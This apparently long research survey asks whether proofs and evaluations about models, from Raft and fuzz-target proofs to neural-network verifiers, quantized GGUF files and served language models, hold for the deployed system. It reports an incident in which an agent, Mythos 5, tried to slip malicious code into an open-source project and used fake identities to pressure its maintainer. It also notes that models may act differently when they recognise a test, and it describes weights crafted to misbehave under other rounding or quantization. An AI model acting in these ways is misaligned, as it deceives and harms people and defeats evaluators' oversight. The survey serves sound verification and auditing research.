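Hundreds of groups have implemented Raft, usually by following its published guide without formally checking their code against the TLA+ specification. In 2026 Lim reported that Antithesis, which sells a testing platform for distributed systems, had tested several of these implementations and found bugs in every one. The implementations tested included HashiCorp Raft, which underlies widely used infrastructure tools such as Consul and Vault.

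The test needed no formal model. Antithesis ran three servers in a simulator that delays and cuts their network connections while they receive random commands. Each server keeps a running hash, a short number computed from all the commands it has applied so far. Raft guarantees that any two servers with the same number of applied commands have applied the same ones, so their hashes should match. In one run, the three hashes matched after 243 commands and differed after the 244th.

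The most serious bug in HashiCorp Raft came from an optimization. Leaders regularly send short messages called heartbeats to show they are still active. HashiCorp's program handles heartbeats on a separate thread, probably to avoid unnecessary elections. Suppose server A leads term 5 and has not yet been notified that server B has won term 6. While A is preparing a client's command for its log, B's heartbeat arrives and the other thread changes A's term number to 6. A then labels the command with term 6 and sends it. The other servers cannot distinguish it from a command sent by B, the real leader of term 6, so different servers can permanently store different commands at the same position.

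Raft's design assumes that a server finishes handling one message before it starts on the next. HashiCorp's server works differently, so the protocol's proof, though correct, does not apply to it. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in Verdi, which also implements Raft but has machine-checked proofs. This suggests that such bugs enter when programmers translate the design into code by hand.

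Trace checking might have caught the heartbeat bug if a test had produced the right timing. It would have been less likely to catch another HashiCorp bug, in which a server that has fallen behind receives a complete copy of the data but keeps its old, conflicting log. The server then rejects every update, and the leader keeps sending new copies. According to Raft's guide, programmers should discard the log in this situation. The TLA+ specification does not cover these copies, so there would have been nothing to compare the recorded steps with.

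### Proofs about compiled code for 123 libraries

Engineers can also prove the property directly about the compiled program, without having to relate that program to a separate model of the source. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude did this for 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's program for fuzzing open-source software.

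OSS-Fuzz tests a library through small programs that each pass a string of bytes to some of the library's functions. Claude proved that 239 of these programs, compiled for a RISC-V processor, exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without crashing, misusing memory or failing an assertion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee holds within a formal model of the processor and of Linux. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and sometimes had to fix the library before it could complete the proof.

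The theorems cover every input, which fuzzing cannot do in practice. At a million inputs a second, a fuzzer would need over 500,000 years to try every 8-byte input. The theorems are also about the machine code itself, so a compiler error cannot invalidate them.

The theorems about the 123 verified libraries are narrow. They don't cover applications that call functions the test program never uses, or that call the same functions in a different order. The test programs are single-threaded, so the theorems also don't cover errors that arise when several threads share data. Most people run these libraries on Intel or ARM processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code from the code that was verified. Unlike seL4's correctness proof, these theorems also allow code to return a wrong answer without crashing.

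The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) are about 900 times the size of the seL4 proofs in 2013. Nobody could read that much, so users have to rely on the proof checker. A reviewer's time is better spent on the theorem statements and the models of RISC-V and Linux.

### What each method lets engineers conclude

The methods differ most in what they support about cases that nobody has tried:

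| Method | Example | What carries over to the running code | Where errors can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation validation | seL4 | Properties that refinement preserves, for every input | Assembly code, hardware and the processor model |
| Proof about compiled code | 123 libraries | The proved property itself, for every input under 64 MB | Other uses of the library; other processors; wrong answers |
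| Differential testing | Cedar | Agreement with the model on sampled inputs | Inputs that the generator rarely or never produces |
| Trace checking | CCF | Recorded runs are consistent with the model | Unrecorded runs and gaps in the log |
| Tests generated from a model | MongoDB's mobile database | Agreement on every case within small limits | Larger cases |
| Fault injection without a model | Raft implementations | Nothing from a proof; sampled runs satisfy a property | Untested timings and unchecked properties |

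Only the two methods that end in a proof establish anything definite about untried cases. The others still make the model more useful, because a theorem about Cedar's Lean version is much better evidence about the Rust version once the two have been compared millions of times. These other methods also find bugs in models, which a proof about the model cannot do if the model is consistently wrong.

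Teams settle for samples mainly to save developers' time. Howard and colleagues chose model checking over full proofs for this reason, and suggested that AI-assisted verification might eventually make the compromise unnecessary. Two years later, Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries show that the compromise is already unnecessary for some narrow properties, such as not crashing. Proving that a large program matches a detailed model is harder, because someone first has to write a good model.

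## Does a proof about a neural network hold for the network that runs?

Writing a good formal model is often the hardest part of verifying a program. For a neural network, training provides one with little extra work, because the weights define a mathematical function. Researchers have built automatic verifiers that prove properties of such functions. But computers round as they calculate, in ways that depend on the hardware and software, so the same weights can give different outputs on different machines.

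### What a robustness proof covers

Most neural network verifiers check *robustness*, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Suppose a network labels an image x of a handwritten digit as a 7. It is robust at x, for a radius ε, if it gives every image within distance ε of x the same label:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⟹ class(x′) = class(x).

The region contains too many images to test, so many verifiers use *bound propagation*, which is interval analysis applied layer by layer. Take a neuron that computes 2a − b + 0.5. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the smallest possible result is 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0, and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.6. The next layer starts from that interval. At the end, the verifier subtracts the score of each other digit from the score for 7. If the lower end of every resulting interval is above zero, no image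 in the region can change the answer. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) write in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the best tools can handle networks with more than a million neurons.

### One set of weights, several functions

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two networks with the same weights θ. The theoretical network f(x; θ) is a function on real numbers. The deployed network r(x; θ, E) also depends on its environment E, which includes the number format, hardware, software library and order of operations. If that order can vary from run to run, r is a set of possible outputs.

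Real and floating-point arithmetic can give different results for a sum of just three numbers. In real arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it is 0, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 (16,777,217) and rounds it to 2²⁴. The 64-bit format has enough digits to represent it exactly and gives 1. Reordering the sum as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

A neuron may add up thousands of products, and the person who deploys the network seldom chooses the order. Graphics processors usually split a long sum into parts, add up the parts in parallel and combine the results. The split can depend on the chip, the library and even how many inputs the processor handles at once.

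### Theoretical and practical soundness

Verifiers also run on computers, so their calculations involve rounding. Careful designers make the verifier round the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, so that the interval always contains the real-valued result. Szász and colleagues call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its conclusions are correct for f, and *practically sound* if they are correct for every output that the deployed network r might produce. They prove that a theoretically sound verifier need not be practically sound.

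One of their counterexamples adds 1, 1 and 2²⁴. A verifier that adds the ones first gets 2 and then 2²⁴ + 2. The 32-bit format can represent both results exactly, so the verifier's interval contains only 16,777,218. A computer that starts with 2²⁴ and adds each 1 separately loses both to rounding. Its answer, 16,777,216, is outside the interval.

Interval bounds are safe if the verifier uses the same number format and adds in the same order as the deployed network. Each rounded result then lies within the interval for that step, and by induction so does the final output. If the order can vary, the verifier could instead compute the sums in the two orders that give the smallest and largest results, but nobody knows an efficient way to find those orders. Simple rules for finding them fail. For example, with 2²⁴ and three copies of 1.25, adding from largest to smallest gives 2²⁴ + 6, while adding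 the small numbers first gives 2²⁴ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme orders is computationally intractable in general. Verifiers that track dependencies between neurons have the same weakness, because on a plain sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic or something very close to it.

### A test of ten verifier configurations

Szász and colleagues altered a digit-recognizing network so that it works normally in some computing environments and gives wrong answers in others. One version scored 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, whereas random guessing would score about 10%. The accuracy of other versions depended on the order of operations. On a graphics processor running the PyTorch library, one of these scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at once.

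They then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on the altered networks, using 100 test images. Each network can go wrong in some environment, so a practically sound verifier should not certify any of the images.

| What makes the network fail | Environments in which it failed | Configurations that refused every image |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 1 of 2 formats | 0 of 10 |
| Order of operations, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
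| Order of operations, harder to detect | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of operations, hardest to detect | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

No configuration detected all four, so none is practically sound. Even the four successes in the third row may have been luck, because those verifiers use wider intervals or may have added in a different order.

These results face two possible objections. A verifier working in 64-bit arithmetic offers no guarantee about a 32-bit deployment, and the hardest network never failed in the environments tested. The first objection is fair to the tools, but it helps only users who know which format a proof assumes. Szász and colleagues reply to the second that nobody can easily list every order a complex environment might use. Neither objection applies to the network in the third row. It failed in a real environment, and six configurations still certified some of its images.

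### Networks that nobody has tampered with

These results show that a proof about f gives no protection against someone who controls the weights and knows where the network will run. We can conclude much less from them about ordinary networks, whose weights nobody has chosen to exploit rounding.

The first systematic attack of this kind used ordinary trained networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) darkened images until a verifier could only just certify them, then found nearby images that the running network classified differently. The attack worked because the darkened images were so close to the limit of what the verifier would certify. Jia and Rinard also compared five implementations of the same type of layer and found that each had a different pattern of rounding errors.

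More typical images seem to be much safer. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) studied three ordinary 32-bit networks and a certifier that is formally verified but assumes that the network computes with real numbers. For each test image certified at the usual radius, an automated search looked within that radius for an image that the running network labels differently, and found none. When the search could also choose the certified image, it found counterexamples, but only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, whereas the usual radii are between 0.141 and 0.3. A failed search does not prove that there are no counterexamples, but the result makes sense because the rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most images pass the certifier's check by a wide margin.

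Murray then manipulated the weights to make the rounding errors much larger, while hardly changing the real-valued function or the test accuracy. This time the search refuted 24, 204 and 370 certificates for the three networks at the usual radii, which was 7.9% of the certified images in the worst case. A certifier that analyzes networks only in real arithmetic cannot distinguish the manipulated networks from the originals.

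In another check on ordinary networks, Manino and colleagues translated networks from a verification competition into C and reran inputs known to violate 208 safety properties. The C programs also violated 206 of them.

Rounding poses little risk to people who train their own network and run it in 32-bit arithmetic. Relying on a certificate for a network from an untrusted source is much riskier. Lower precision also reduces the safety margin. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found counterexamples at radii up to about 0.009, thousands of times larger than in 32-bit arithmetic.

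### Leaving room for rounding

One remedy is to prove a limit on the rounding error and require a larger margin. Murray does this with a layer-by-layer error bound like the one in the earlier ten-layer network example.

Let m be the amount by which the winning class beats a rival at x, as the running network computes it. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of that margin in real arithmetic, so a change of ε in the input can reduce the margin by at most L·ε. The certifier accepts x if, for every rival,

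m − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ bounds how far rounding can move the margin at x, and E₂ bounds how far it can move the margin at any other input in the region. The proof needs both because the Lipschitz constant applies only to the real-valued network. The proof first uses E₁ to get from the running network's margin at x to the real-valued margin, then uses the Lipschitz constant to bound the change between x and the nearby input, and finally uses E₂ to get back to the running network's margin. If m is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, then m − Lε is 0.5, so the input passes if E₁ + E₂ is below 0.5.

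The rounding bound holds for any order of addition, although the machine-checked version of the proof covers only one fixed order. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the absolute values of the three numbers add up to about 2²⁵. Each of the two additions can introduce a relative error of up to 2⁻²⁴, so the bound allows a total error of about 2 · 2⁻²⁴ · 2²⁵ = 4. The interval, from −3 to 5, contains both possible answers, 0 and 1, but it is very wide, so accounting for rounding this way makes some inputs impossible to certify.

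Murray measured this cost on six networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic:

| Task | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, allowing for rounding | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
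| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The last column replaces some worst-case limits with measurements. Engineers can take these before deployment by running the same network in 64-bit arithmetic. The loss is largest for photographs because the rounding bound grows with the size of the input, and these inputs are very large compared with the radius. A network of the same shape that recognizes 62 kinds of character loses only 1.16 percentage points.

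The standard check takes 2 to 8 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-time calculation of up to about three minutes per network. Allowing for rounding doesn't reduce the number of inputs the certifier accepts in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic both the certifier and the older verifier ERAN accept none. This is a serious limitation because many AI chips favor 16-bit or even 8-bit formats. The theory also doesn't cover specialized accelerators or operations that a library has merged for speed, and the certifier is an unverified Python program of about 2,000 lines.

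### Verifying the C code

Engineers can also try to verify the program that does the arithmetic. C source code specifies the number formats and largely fixes the order of operations, so software verifiers can in principle reason about rounding exactly.

Manino and colleagues show why this matters with SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to each neuron's output:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|).

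In real arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x / (1 + |x|), always increases as x increases. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but SoftSign(15.00000286) is about 0.93749994, which is smaller. Adding 1 to the second input gives a denominator just above 16, where 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16. The computer rounds this denominator up, which makes the result smaller.

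They tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3% and no answer for the rest. They solved 42% of the problems about single layers, but only 3% of those about networks trained for control tasks such as docking a spacecraft.

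The most productive verifier, CBMC, was right 371 times and wrong 121 times. All its mistakes were false alarms, which waste time but don't certify anything unsafe. Another verifier, PeSCo, declared ten faulty programs safe. ESBMC made no mistakes but solved only 162 problems. Later versions have not improved steadily. The 2025 version solved 231 problems but got ten others wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no mistakes.

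A successful proof of this kind would apply to a small device that runs the same C program, but not to a graphics processor that runs the same weights with different code. It would also depend on the compiler and the math library, since libraries may differ in how they round functions such as the exponential.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach in the proof assistant Lean. Developers normally export a trained network to another format before verifying it, and the export can change what the network computes. Some exporters record only the operations from one run, so they miss branches the network would take on other inputs. In TorchLean, the developer defines the network once and uses that definition both to run it and to prove things about it. Lean can interpret the definition with real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals. But fast calculations on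 graphics processors still use outside code that nobody has proved correct, so a proof about the network may not hold when it runs that way.

### Quantized networks and integer arithmetic

A proof about a network does not automatically apply to a quantized copy, because the copy computes a different function. But quantization can make the rounding problem simpler. Jia and Rinard suggested using quantized networks to avoid floating-point errors, and Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits after the point, as a possible way to achieve practical soundness.

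Fixed-point numbers are scaled integers, and adding integers in a different order does not change the sum unless it overflows. Suppose a chip multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit inputs and adds the products in a 32-bit integer. No product is larger than 128 × 128 = 16,384, so the chip can add up to 131,071 products in any order without overflow. The chip rounds only when it converts the total to a smaller format, and a verifier can model that step exactly. The drawback is that the network's numbers are less precise, so it may be less accurate.

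*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that verifying a quantised network is NP-complete when the requirement consists of linear inequalities on the inputs and outputs. The same is true for networks with exact arithmetic. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but no known method quickly solves every case.

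An earlier result suggested that quantization makes verification harder, because it showed that the problem is PSPACE-hard, which most researchers believe is harder than NP-complete. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to a richer specification language that can refer to individual bits. Their own results suggest a narrower explanation. Even in that language, the problem is still NP-complete if the network is already quantized, and it becomes harder only when the verifier receives an exact network and a separate description of the format to convert it to.

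Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantized networks are feasible. But the theorem describes how difficulty grows in the worst case, and they did not build a tool or measure running times. Verifying a network written in C against linear requirements is much the same kind of problem, and current software verifiers solve very few such problems.

### Controlling the arithmetic

Interval bounds become safe again if the deployed network always performs its operations in the same order and the verifier uses that order, number format and rounding rules. Szász and colleagues see such determinism as a great advantage, because they expect practically sound verification to require a prohibitive amount of computation without strong assumptions about the environment. But the proof holds only for that environment, so if a new library version changes the order, somebody has to verify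 the network again.

Fixing the order also slows the computation, because it rules out some ways of dividing work among processors. *TAO* (2025) describes the loss of performance and the engineering work as "non-trivial" but gives no figure. Its method accepts results that differ from a reference by no more than a set tolerance, so operators can keep their fast code. This checks that someone ran the right network but doesn't prove what the network does. For language models, it also raises the separate problem of whether a distributed file matches its source.

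*Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) proposes changing the arithmetic. The method computes the most significant part of each number first and stops once it has enough to make the decision that depends on that number. Many neurons replace negative values with zero, so the decision is whether a sum is positive, and the first part of the sum is often enough to settle it. When it is not, the method keeps computing until the sign is certain, so rounding never changes the decision. A proof about the real-valued network would then apply much more directly to the device.

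In one example network, the method made 5.29 million such sign decisions in the layers that detect local patterns. It needed more than one 8-bit block of the number for only 0.4% of them, and never more than two. In layers that choose the largest of several values, it needed more than one block for 18.3% of comparisons, and as many as 1,151 when two values were exactly equal.

The software version works, but Kushner and colleagues say it has significant overhead, which they do not quantify. To reduce the overhead, they are designing a chip for small safety-critical devices, but they had not finished the chip by July 2026.

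## Is the language model being served the one that was evaluated?

Most evidence about the safety of language models comes from evaluations, in which people give a model tasks and record what it does. Like proofs, evaluation results may not carry over to the deployed system. The evaluators test one set of weights, run by one program with particular instructions and tools, and other people rely on the result for any product with the same name. But someone may have converted the weights to a smaller format since the evaluation, or the product may run them on different servers, with a prompt or filter that the evaluators never saw.

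### Signed weights and quantized files

A developer who releases a model's weights can sign them. Signing software computes a hash of each file, a short number that in practice no two different files share, and the developer signs the hashes with a secret key. Anyone who downloads a file can recompute its hash and check the signature, which shows that the file is identical to the one the developer released.

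Many people who run models on their own computers download a quantized copy in a format called GGUF instead of loading the signed weights. A third party usually makes this copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines whether anyone can check that such a copy comes from the signed weights.

To make a quantized copy, a program divides the weights into blocks. It stores a scale for each block and a small whole number, called a code, for each weight, chosen so that scale × code is close to the original weight. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.31 gets the code 3, which represents 0.30. The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest total error. It may count errors in some weights more heavily, using a calibration file that records how the model used its weights on sample text. Tiny rounding differences in this search can change the stored codes. For example,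 a weight of 0.35 gets the code 4 if the scale is 0.0999, but 3 if it is 0.1001.

The person who made the copy can also sign it, but the signature shows only who made the copy. Someone who tampered with the weights could sign the altered file just as easily.

### Rebuilding a file from what its publisher discloses

Reproducible builds are a remedy for this problem in ordinary software. Independent people recompile the published source code and check that they get the same file, bit for bit. This works for over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux.

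Liu and Tsai applied the same standard to the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in August 2026. Two had no GGUF weight file, which left 198. For each one, they checked whether a third party could get the original weights and any calibration file, and whether the publisher had recorded the version and build settings of the quantizing program. None met all these conditions, and 148 lacked only the record of the version and build settings. GGUF has no field for this information. Of the 198 descriptions, 19 named the program's release, but none gave the full build settings.

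The result is therefore about documentation. Liu and Tsai stress that the files are not impossible to reproduce, and they rebuilt several to show it. They chose four repositories whose publisher discloses more than most, and tried to rebuild two files from each, one with roughly 4 bits per weight and one with 8. Using only the published descriptions, they matched only one of the eight files. With two further inputs, they matched seven on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs, and five on an ARM processor.

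The first missing input was the precision of each part of the model. The descriptions name a standard 4-bit preset, but for three of the four models the publisher had stored some parts at higher precision. The second was a compiler setting that determines whether the processor calculates a·b + c in one step or two. For example, if a processor that keeps three significant digits calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 in two steps, it rounds the product to 5.61 and gets 0.01. In one step, it rounds only at the end and gets 0.0088. Differences like this can change which scale the search selects.

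A verifier could work out both inputs, because the file lists the precision of each part and the compiler setting is either on or off. Someone willing to guess the build settings could rebuild at least 3 of the 198 files this way. The true number may be much higher, since Liu and Tsai attempted only a few.

The file that never matched came from an older release of the quantizing program, whose output also depends on which instructions the processor supports. The two additional failures on ARM matter less because they came from blocks of zeros that the two processors store differently, so every weight still has the same value.

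The calibration file was a bigger obstacle. Liu and Tsai recomputed it from the same sample text, and the new values typically differed from the published ones by about 0.005%. Using the recomputed file still changed 141 of the 335 arrays of weights in the quantized file. Publishers therefore have to supply the calibration file itself.

New files would be easier to check if the quantizing program, llama.cpp, were set to always use the two-step calculation. With that setting, the x86 and ARM processors produced identical files for all four formats that Liu and Tsai compared in one release. The model's prediction error rose by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. The setting was not the default as of September 2026.

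A quantized copy computes a different function from the original weights, so the evaluator has to test the copy itself, even if a rebuild matches it exactly. Attackers can prepare weights that behave normally at full precision and misbehave once quantized. A rebuild of such a file would still match, because the quantization was honest. Quantized files can also be faulty by accident. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines whether public quantized models work at all, and Liu and Tsai report that it found defects in official files that gave no sign of a problem.

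### Three bugs between the weights and the user

People who use a model through a company's servers have no weights file to check. The answers they get also depend on everything else the company uses to serve the model. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs in the infrastructure that serves the models.

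The first bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version of the model with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed traffic. The peak was only 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and below 0.0004% on Google's. An evaluator who used Sonnet 4 through Google would almost certainly have missed a problem that affected many of Anthropic's direct customers.

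The second was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

The third bug was in a compiler. The model calculated its probabilities in 16-bit arithmetic, but the compiler converted some operations to 32-bit arithmetic for speed. Different operations could then produce different results for which token was most likely, and sometimes the most likely token was dropped from consideration. Engineers had added a workaround for a related symptom in December 2024. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper error in a fast, approximate method for selecting the most likely tokens. The error appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after that method and whether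 debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company switched to an exact selection method and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use. The software engineer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which check individual pieces of code, and the plan to rely more on evaluations. His criticism seems fair for the compiler bug, since directly checking that selection keeps the most likely token is a much more sensitive test than a benchmark score. Such a check would not have caught the misrouted requests, though evaluations on the live servers might have.

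### The same request, different answers

A hosted model can also give different answers to the same request when nothing is broken. This is usually because the software picks tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so the answers should be identical, but in practice they often differ.

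Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that rounding in a served language model varies mainly because the batch size varies. The batch size is the number of requests the server handles together, so it depends on how many other people are using the server. It affects how the software splits up long sums, as it did for one of Szász and colleagues' altered networks, and this changes the rounding. People often attribute the variation to a graphics processor's cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of addition. This explanation is mostly wrong for language models, because the operations they use give identical results when repeated on identical data.

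Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When Thinking Machines replaced the relevant operations with versions that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same.

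In a speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, adopted the approach. Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that it slows the server by a fixed amount no matter how few users need repeatable answers.

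It would be much easier to check that the served model is the evaluated one if the same request always produced the same answer. An auditor with the same weights, software and hardware could then rerun a request and compare the two answers token by token. If answers vary between runs, the auditor can't conclude from a single mismatch that the model is different, and has to compare many answers statistically.

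### Testing an API from the outside

Many companies sell API access to the same openly released models. A company can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), an earlier study compared the outputs of various companies' Llama models with those of the original weights and found that a third of the services deviated. An honest company's service can also deviate if the company quantizes the model or changes its settings.

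Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that tolerates such differences. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model's weights, and uses it to measure how surprising each answer is. The surprisal of a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the claimed model gave it. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with probability 1/1,000 has 6.9. For each answer, the auditor computes

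z = (total surprisal − expected total) / standard deviation,

where the expected total and the standard deviation are those for tokens that the claimed model picks itself. If an answer's total is 60, the expected total is 30 and the standard deviation is 10, then z is 3.

A company that uses a higher temperature makes all its answers somewhat more surprising. The auditor therefore first finds the temperature at which the batch's z values average about zero, then counts the answers that still have a z above 3. Answers from a different model tend to stand out individually, so their z usually stays above 3 after this adjustment. In the main experiments, the auditor raised an alarm if more than a set number of the 200 answers had a z above 3. This limit ranged from 5 to 8, depending on the model and the type of request. Mei and colleagues set the limits by running the claimed models under many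 legitimate settings.

The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 services that appeared to be honest. Mei and colleagues then mixed in real answers from other models. When 10% of answers came from a substitute, an audit of 200 requests detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. Such an audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges. In their comparison, two earlier tests never detected 10% substitution when set to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

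The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one experiment with long answers, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when the older release supplied 100 of the 400 answers. This is a serious gap for someone relying on a safety evaluation, because developers may change a model's safety training between releases.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as the same model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) treats a copy quantized to 4 bits as a substitution that an audit should detect, whereas Mei and colleagues count 8-bit and 4-bit copies as legitimate. Their choice makes sense for catching dishonest companies, but it means a service can pass the audit with a quantized copy that nobody has evaluated. Their test is more sensitive to prompts. When a service added its own system prompt (the standing instructions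 a model receives before the user's request), the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

Outsiders cannot use this test on closed models such as Claude, because they don't have the weights. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a third situation, in which a service's behavior changes while its provider considers the model to be the same, as happened with Anthropic's three bugs. Methods that compare one model with another may miss such changes.

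### Prompts, tools and safeguards

A product can change even when the weights and the servers stay the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, again reported worse results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes in the product:

- From March 4 to April 7, the default setting had the model think less before answering.
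- From March 26 to April 10, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once been idle for over an hour, so the model forgot why it had made its choices.
- From April 16 to April 20, the system prompt told the model to keep its text very short.

The company had tested the new prompt for several weeks and found no loss of quality. Later, one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop. The API was unaffected throughout, so someone who evaluated the same models through the API would have seen none of these problems.

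Evaluators sometimes deliberately test a configuration that differs from the deployed one. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on hacking challenges in simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

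This shows that the model can deceive people without being told to, since one run is enough to establish that. It is much weaker evidence of how often a deployed product would do so. The rate of ten in 122 comes from one kind of task under unusual conditions, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI notes that the configurations it tested are not commercially available, and that it cannot yet say how likely the behavior is elsewhere. The test also cannot show that the classifiers would have stopped the attack, which would require repeating the runs with the classifiers on.

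A clean result from such a permissive test carries over to the product more easily. Suppose a model with internet access and no filters never completes a certain attack in testing. If the product only adds a filter that ends suspicious runs, it can do nothing that the tested system could not, so it refines the tested system. This argument fails if the agent can try something else after an action is blocked, or if the product has a tool or prompt that the evaluators did not include. The clean runs are also only a sample of the tested system's behavior, so they don't rule out the attack.

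Even testing an exact copy of the product's configuration may not show how the deployed model behaves, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it, even with identical weights. Models can also mistake a real environment for a test. In its review of other cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet.

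### What hashes, rebuilds and attestation prove

A company can use hardware attestation to give its customers stronger evidence of what its servers run. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment. The hardware hashes the program and the data loaded there, including the model's weights, and signs the hashes. A customer can compare these hashes with the ones they expect.

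| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed hash | The file contains the bytes that the signer released | Whether the file is a faithful copy of another model; what a remote server loads |
| Bit-for-bit rebuild | The stated conversion produces this file from the stated inputs | Whether the inputs are trustworthy; how the converted model behaves |
| Hardware attestation | The server ran the program and weights with these hashes | Whether the program is correct; anything outside the hashed material |

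Attestation depends on secure hardware isolation. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls attestation a strong guarantee about code and weights, but points out that providers must be willing to offer it and have suitable hardware. Customers also need trustworthy hashes to compare against, which requires open-source serving software.

Attestation would not have exposed Anthropic's compiler bug, because the faulty program was the one the company meant to run. It might have exposed the misrouted requests if the hash had covered each server's configuration.

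To connect an evaluation to a product, evaluators could record hashes of the system they test, including its prompt, tools and filters, and customers could later check that the product's hashes match. But they would soon stop matching. Anthropic introduced or reversed one of the three Claude Code changes six times in under seven weeks, and the hashes would have changed each time. Somebody would have to decide which changes require a new evaluation. Anthropic now says that every change to Claude Code's system prompt requires one.

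## Can an interpretable replacement stand in for the original network?

Hashes can tie an evaluation to a particular set of weights, but they don't explain how the model produces its answers. Without an explanation, it is hard to predict what the model will do on untested inputs. Interpretability researchers look for an explanation inside the network, often by studying a replacement network, a more readable copy of part of the original. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the fidelity of these replacements to the original among the field's open problems.

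### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

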